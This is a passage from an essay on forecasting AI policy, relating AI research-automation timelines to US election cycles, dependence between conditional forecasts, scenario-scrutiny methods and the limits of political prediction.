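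For laws, the most useful evidence comes from *Persistence in Policy*, in which the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracked more than 800 state policies that were the subject of close US referendums since 1900. Chance largely decides very close votes, so the measures that barely passed should otherwise resemble the ones that barely failed. Comparing the two groups therefore isolates the effect of the vote. Freitas-Groff found that passing raised the chance of a policy being in operation by more than 40 percentage points, even 20, 40 or 100 years later. He argues that the effect lasts because people stop paying attention to an issue after the vote.

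This supports assuming a high survival rate for a testing statute once Congress has passed it. It also suggests that a bill that narrowly fails in 2027 might stay dead for a long time, as Canada's AI bill has so far. But evidence from state referendums of the past century may not apply well to AI laws. An AI law would probably stay in the news, and a fixed computing threshold can become outdated within a few years.

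Base rates have worked less well for forecasting AI progress itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. Some experts told the blog that these errors might be a single run of bad luck, since AI capabilities tend to advance together. Others suspected that the usual method of starting from history and adjusting slightly doesn't work well for AI.

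### Who governs when AI automates its own research

Trump's term as US president ends on 20 January 2029. He will almost certainly be in office if AI systems take over AI research before then, but someone else will be president if they do so later.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts for an automated coder have fallen on both sides of that date. The project defines an automated coder as an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become slightly shorter.

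On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. With such a system, a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers without AI. The system could presumably replace programmers too, so the forecast also implies an automated coder by 2027.

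Their main reason was a report from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance.

The evidence is difficult for outsiders to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Even people who expect fast progress disagree about the date. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ramez Naam is more sceptical, arguing in *The Most Important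 Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* implied.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) gives a slower forecast and uses eight parameters instead of the 33 in the AI Futures Project's model.

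The table's percentages are calculated from these dates, assuming that the wait has about a two-thirds chance of being between half and twice the central estimate. None of the forecasters published these percentages.

| Forecast | Milestone | Central date | Chance of arriving before 20 January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (September used here) | 91% |
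| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | 62% |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | 27% |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 (July used here) | 13% |

The first and last rows describe roughly the same milestone. Weighting the two forecasts equally gives a 52% chance that it arrives under Trump, and giving the newer forecast four times as much weight as the older one raises that to 76%.

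If the milestone comes in 2027, Trump will share power with a Democratic Congress, and Andy Burnham and Mark Carney could still be in office in Britain and Canada. By mid-2032, all three countries will have held at least one more national election. In the 2027 case, people who are in office or about to take their seats will have to make most of the rules that apply at the milestone.

Small technical changes can move the milestone from one presidency to another. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the run from automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and continue past the January 2029 inauguration to mid-2029. In July they revised the figure to about 75%. Counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, the run would then last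 from about August 2027 to the end of 2028, finishing a few weeks before Trump leaves office.

Other assumptions matter even more. According to METR, changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls how much harder each doubling of the length of task AI can complete is than the one before. As many as six presidential elections would fall between those dates. A scenario author who is unsure about this parameter can't work out who will be in office when the automated coder arrives just by studying politics.

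### When AI progress and politics affect each other

A forecaster can multiply separate probabilities for AI progress and the election result only if neither affects the other. But fast progress could cause layoffs or frightening incidents, which would help a candidate who promised to require AI tests and make Congress more willing to pass such a requirement.

To include this in the testing example, suppose there is a 50% chance of fast AI progress before the 2028 election. These invented figures average to the same inputs as before.

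| AI progress | Chance that A wins | Statute if A wins | Statute if B wins | Statute overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 70% | 80% | 35% | 66.5% |
| Slow | 40% | 25% | 20% | 22% |

The overall chance of a testing law is still 44%. But many people will care most about the combination of fast progress and no testing law. Treating the two as independent gives that combination a probability of 28% (0.50 × 0.56). The table gives 17% (0.50 × 0.335), because fast progress also makes the law more likely. If fast progress instead persuaded voters and legislators that tests would let China take the lead, assuming independence would make the estimate too low.

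Dependence between the election and AI progress also changes the election's apparent effect. The forecast was 35 points higher if A won than if B won, partly because A tends to win in the futures where Congress is already keen to act. With AI progress held fixed, A's victory adds 45 points in the fast case and 5 in the slow case, an average of 25. The other ten points come from AI progress rather than from A's victory.

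Astral Codex Ten gives a simpler example. If a bad economy makes Democrats more likely to win an election, then a bad economy is also more likely after a Democratic win, but this doesn't show that voting for them harmed it. An accurate conditional forecast can therefore be useless as advice on how to vote.

Adding more variables can bring a conditional forecast closer to a causal one. Ten yes-or-no variables would produce 1,024 branches, too many for a person to forecast but feasible for an AI. However, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did markedly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts who spoke to the blog thought AI systems were still behind the best humans. The institute is now testing causal forecasts in a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which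 is impossible with a US election.

Politics also affects AI progress. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it is conditional on what governments and companies do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a slowdown has a 20% chance, and that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one. The unconditional forecast is then 50% (0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.10). Quoting the 60% as an unconditional prediction would leave out a stated political assumption.

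Some scenario designs handle dependence between assumptions by ruling out combinations. The Centre for Future Generations discarded every combination in which the United States and China escalate their AI rivalry without AI that speeds up AI research, because it judged that governments would not treat AI as urgent enough. It is reasonable to assume that governments are less likely to escalate without such AI, but ruling it out is risky because they can also race when they expect a breakthrough or believe that the other side does.

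### Vivid stories and scenario scrutiny

Adding political detail to a forecast can make it seem more likely even though it becomes less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, although an invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension alone. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

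Forecasters could treat the testing statute the same way. In one vivid scenario, a cyberattack in early 2028 shocks the country, Congress passes Cantwell's framework that spring, Trump signs it and his successor keeps it. If those steps had chances of 50%, 30%, 40% and 90%, each given the ones before, the whole scenario would have about a 5% chance. The 44% covers this route and every other, including a little-noticed amendment to a defence bill.

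Detail is more useful for finding out whether a plan could work. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that people who recommend a policy test it by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each actor is already doing what best serves its interests given what the others are doing. If the writer can't produce such a story, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

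The project's team lists several flaws that this can expose. A call for "democratic, multinational" AI development may turn out to have no content. A retraining programme for displaced workers may rest on a bad analogy, if AI can also learn the jobs they retrain for. An international agreement may depend on countries ignoring their reasons to cheat. While drafting its next scenario, the team noticed that the United States and China paused development before the technology to verify a pause existed, so it added an earlier crash programme to develop that technology.

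The testing statute shows what the method can add to a probability. In one scenario, Congress passes the statute in 2027 and assigns the testing to the Commerce Department's small testing centre. Candidate B wins in 2028, leaves the director's post empty and asks for a smaller budget. A company then submits a model, and 60 days later nobody has tested it. If the law lets the company go ahead anyway, the testing duty is meaningless, but if it doesn't, a president can block any model by neglecting the centre. A drafter who had written this scenario would add a deadline and say what happens when the government misses it.

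The project acknowledges the method's limits. A story follows one path, so it doesn't show which steps the author is confident about, and it would be awkward to write that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability". Writing a story can also make the author overconfident, for the same reason that Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters misjudged Poland. The project therefore suggests writing several scenarios, and treats a plausible story as a minimum requirement for a policy, not as proof that the policy is good.

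A reader commenting under the post objects that the test of interests breaks down with leaders like Trump, whose tariffs and changing export policies seem to follow ego or whim. The project allows for actors who pursue their interests badly if the author explains why, but that is hard to do in advance. Someone writing in early 2025 could have cited American interests to explain either a ban on H20 sales or permission for them, and both happened within four months. Forecasters should therefore test a policy against at least one story in which a leader changes course for no good reason.

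### Whether politics is too unpredictable to model

There is respectable evidence against trying to predict political change. From the 1980s to the early 2000s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did especially badly. Accuracy also fell towards chance for events about five years away.

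AI itself is also hard to forecast. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay connected with the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions in this field. It recommends complementing forecasts by judging strategies across several plausible futures.

That is good advice, but forecasters still need probabilities. A scenario that keeps the same government in power throughout already contains an extreme forecast about the election. Someone choosing between two strategies also has to weigh a bad result in one future against a good result in another, which requires at least a rough idea of how likely each future is.

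Some parts of politics are also more predictable than others. Election dates, term limits and vote thresholds are known years ahead. Most of the scorable forecasts from 2024 about Trump's AI policy came true, largely because he did what his platform had promised. The size of the Democratic victory in 2026 surprised almost everyone, but forecasters already knew when the vote would be and what powers a new majority would gain. Chorev and Predd similarly argue that officials could foresee many of the forces behind the shocks that overturned three presidents' foreign policies, but mostly failed to plan for where those forces might lead.

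Tetlock's later work is more encouraging about near-term forecasting. In forecasting tournaments funded by US intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015, his team found volunteers who consistently beat the average on political questions, most of which covered a year or less. These volunteers started from base rates and updated often, in small steps. A forecast for the end of 2029 covers about three years, which is longer than the periods over which these methods have worked but shorter than those over which experts did no better than chance.

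At that distance a forecaster should probably give a range. Suppose the chance that A wins is between 40% and 60%, and the chance of the statute is between 40% and 80% if A wins and between 10% and 40% if B wins. The overall chance of the statute is then between 22% and 64%.

That range is wide, but it can still be enough to make a practical decision. For example, preparing for mandatory tests might cost an AI company $20 million now, while being unprepared when the law took effect would cost it $200 million. Preparing would be worthwhile if the chance of the law were above 10%, and the whole range is above that. If preparing cost $80 million, the break-even point would be 40%, and the company would need to know more about what Candidate A could get through Congress in 11 months.
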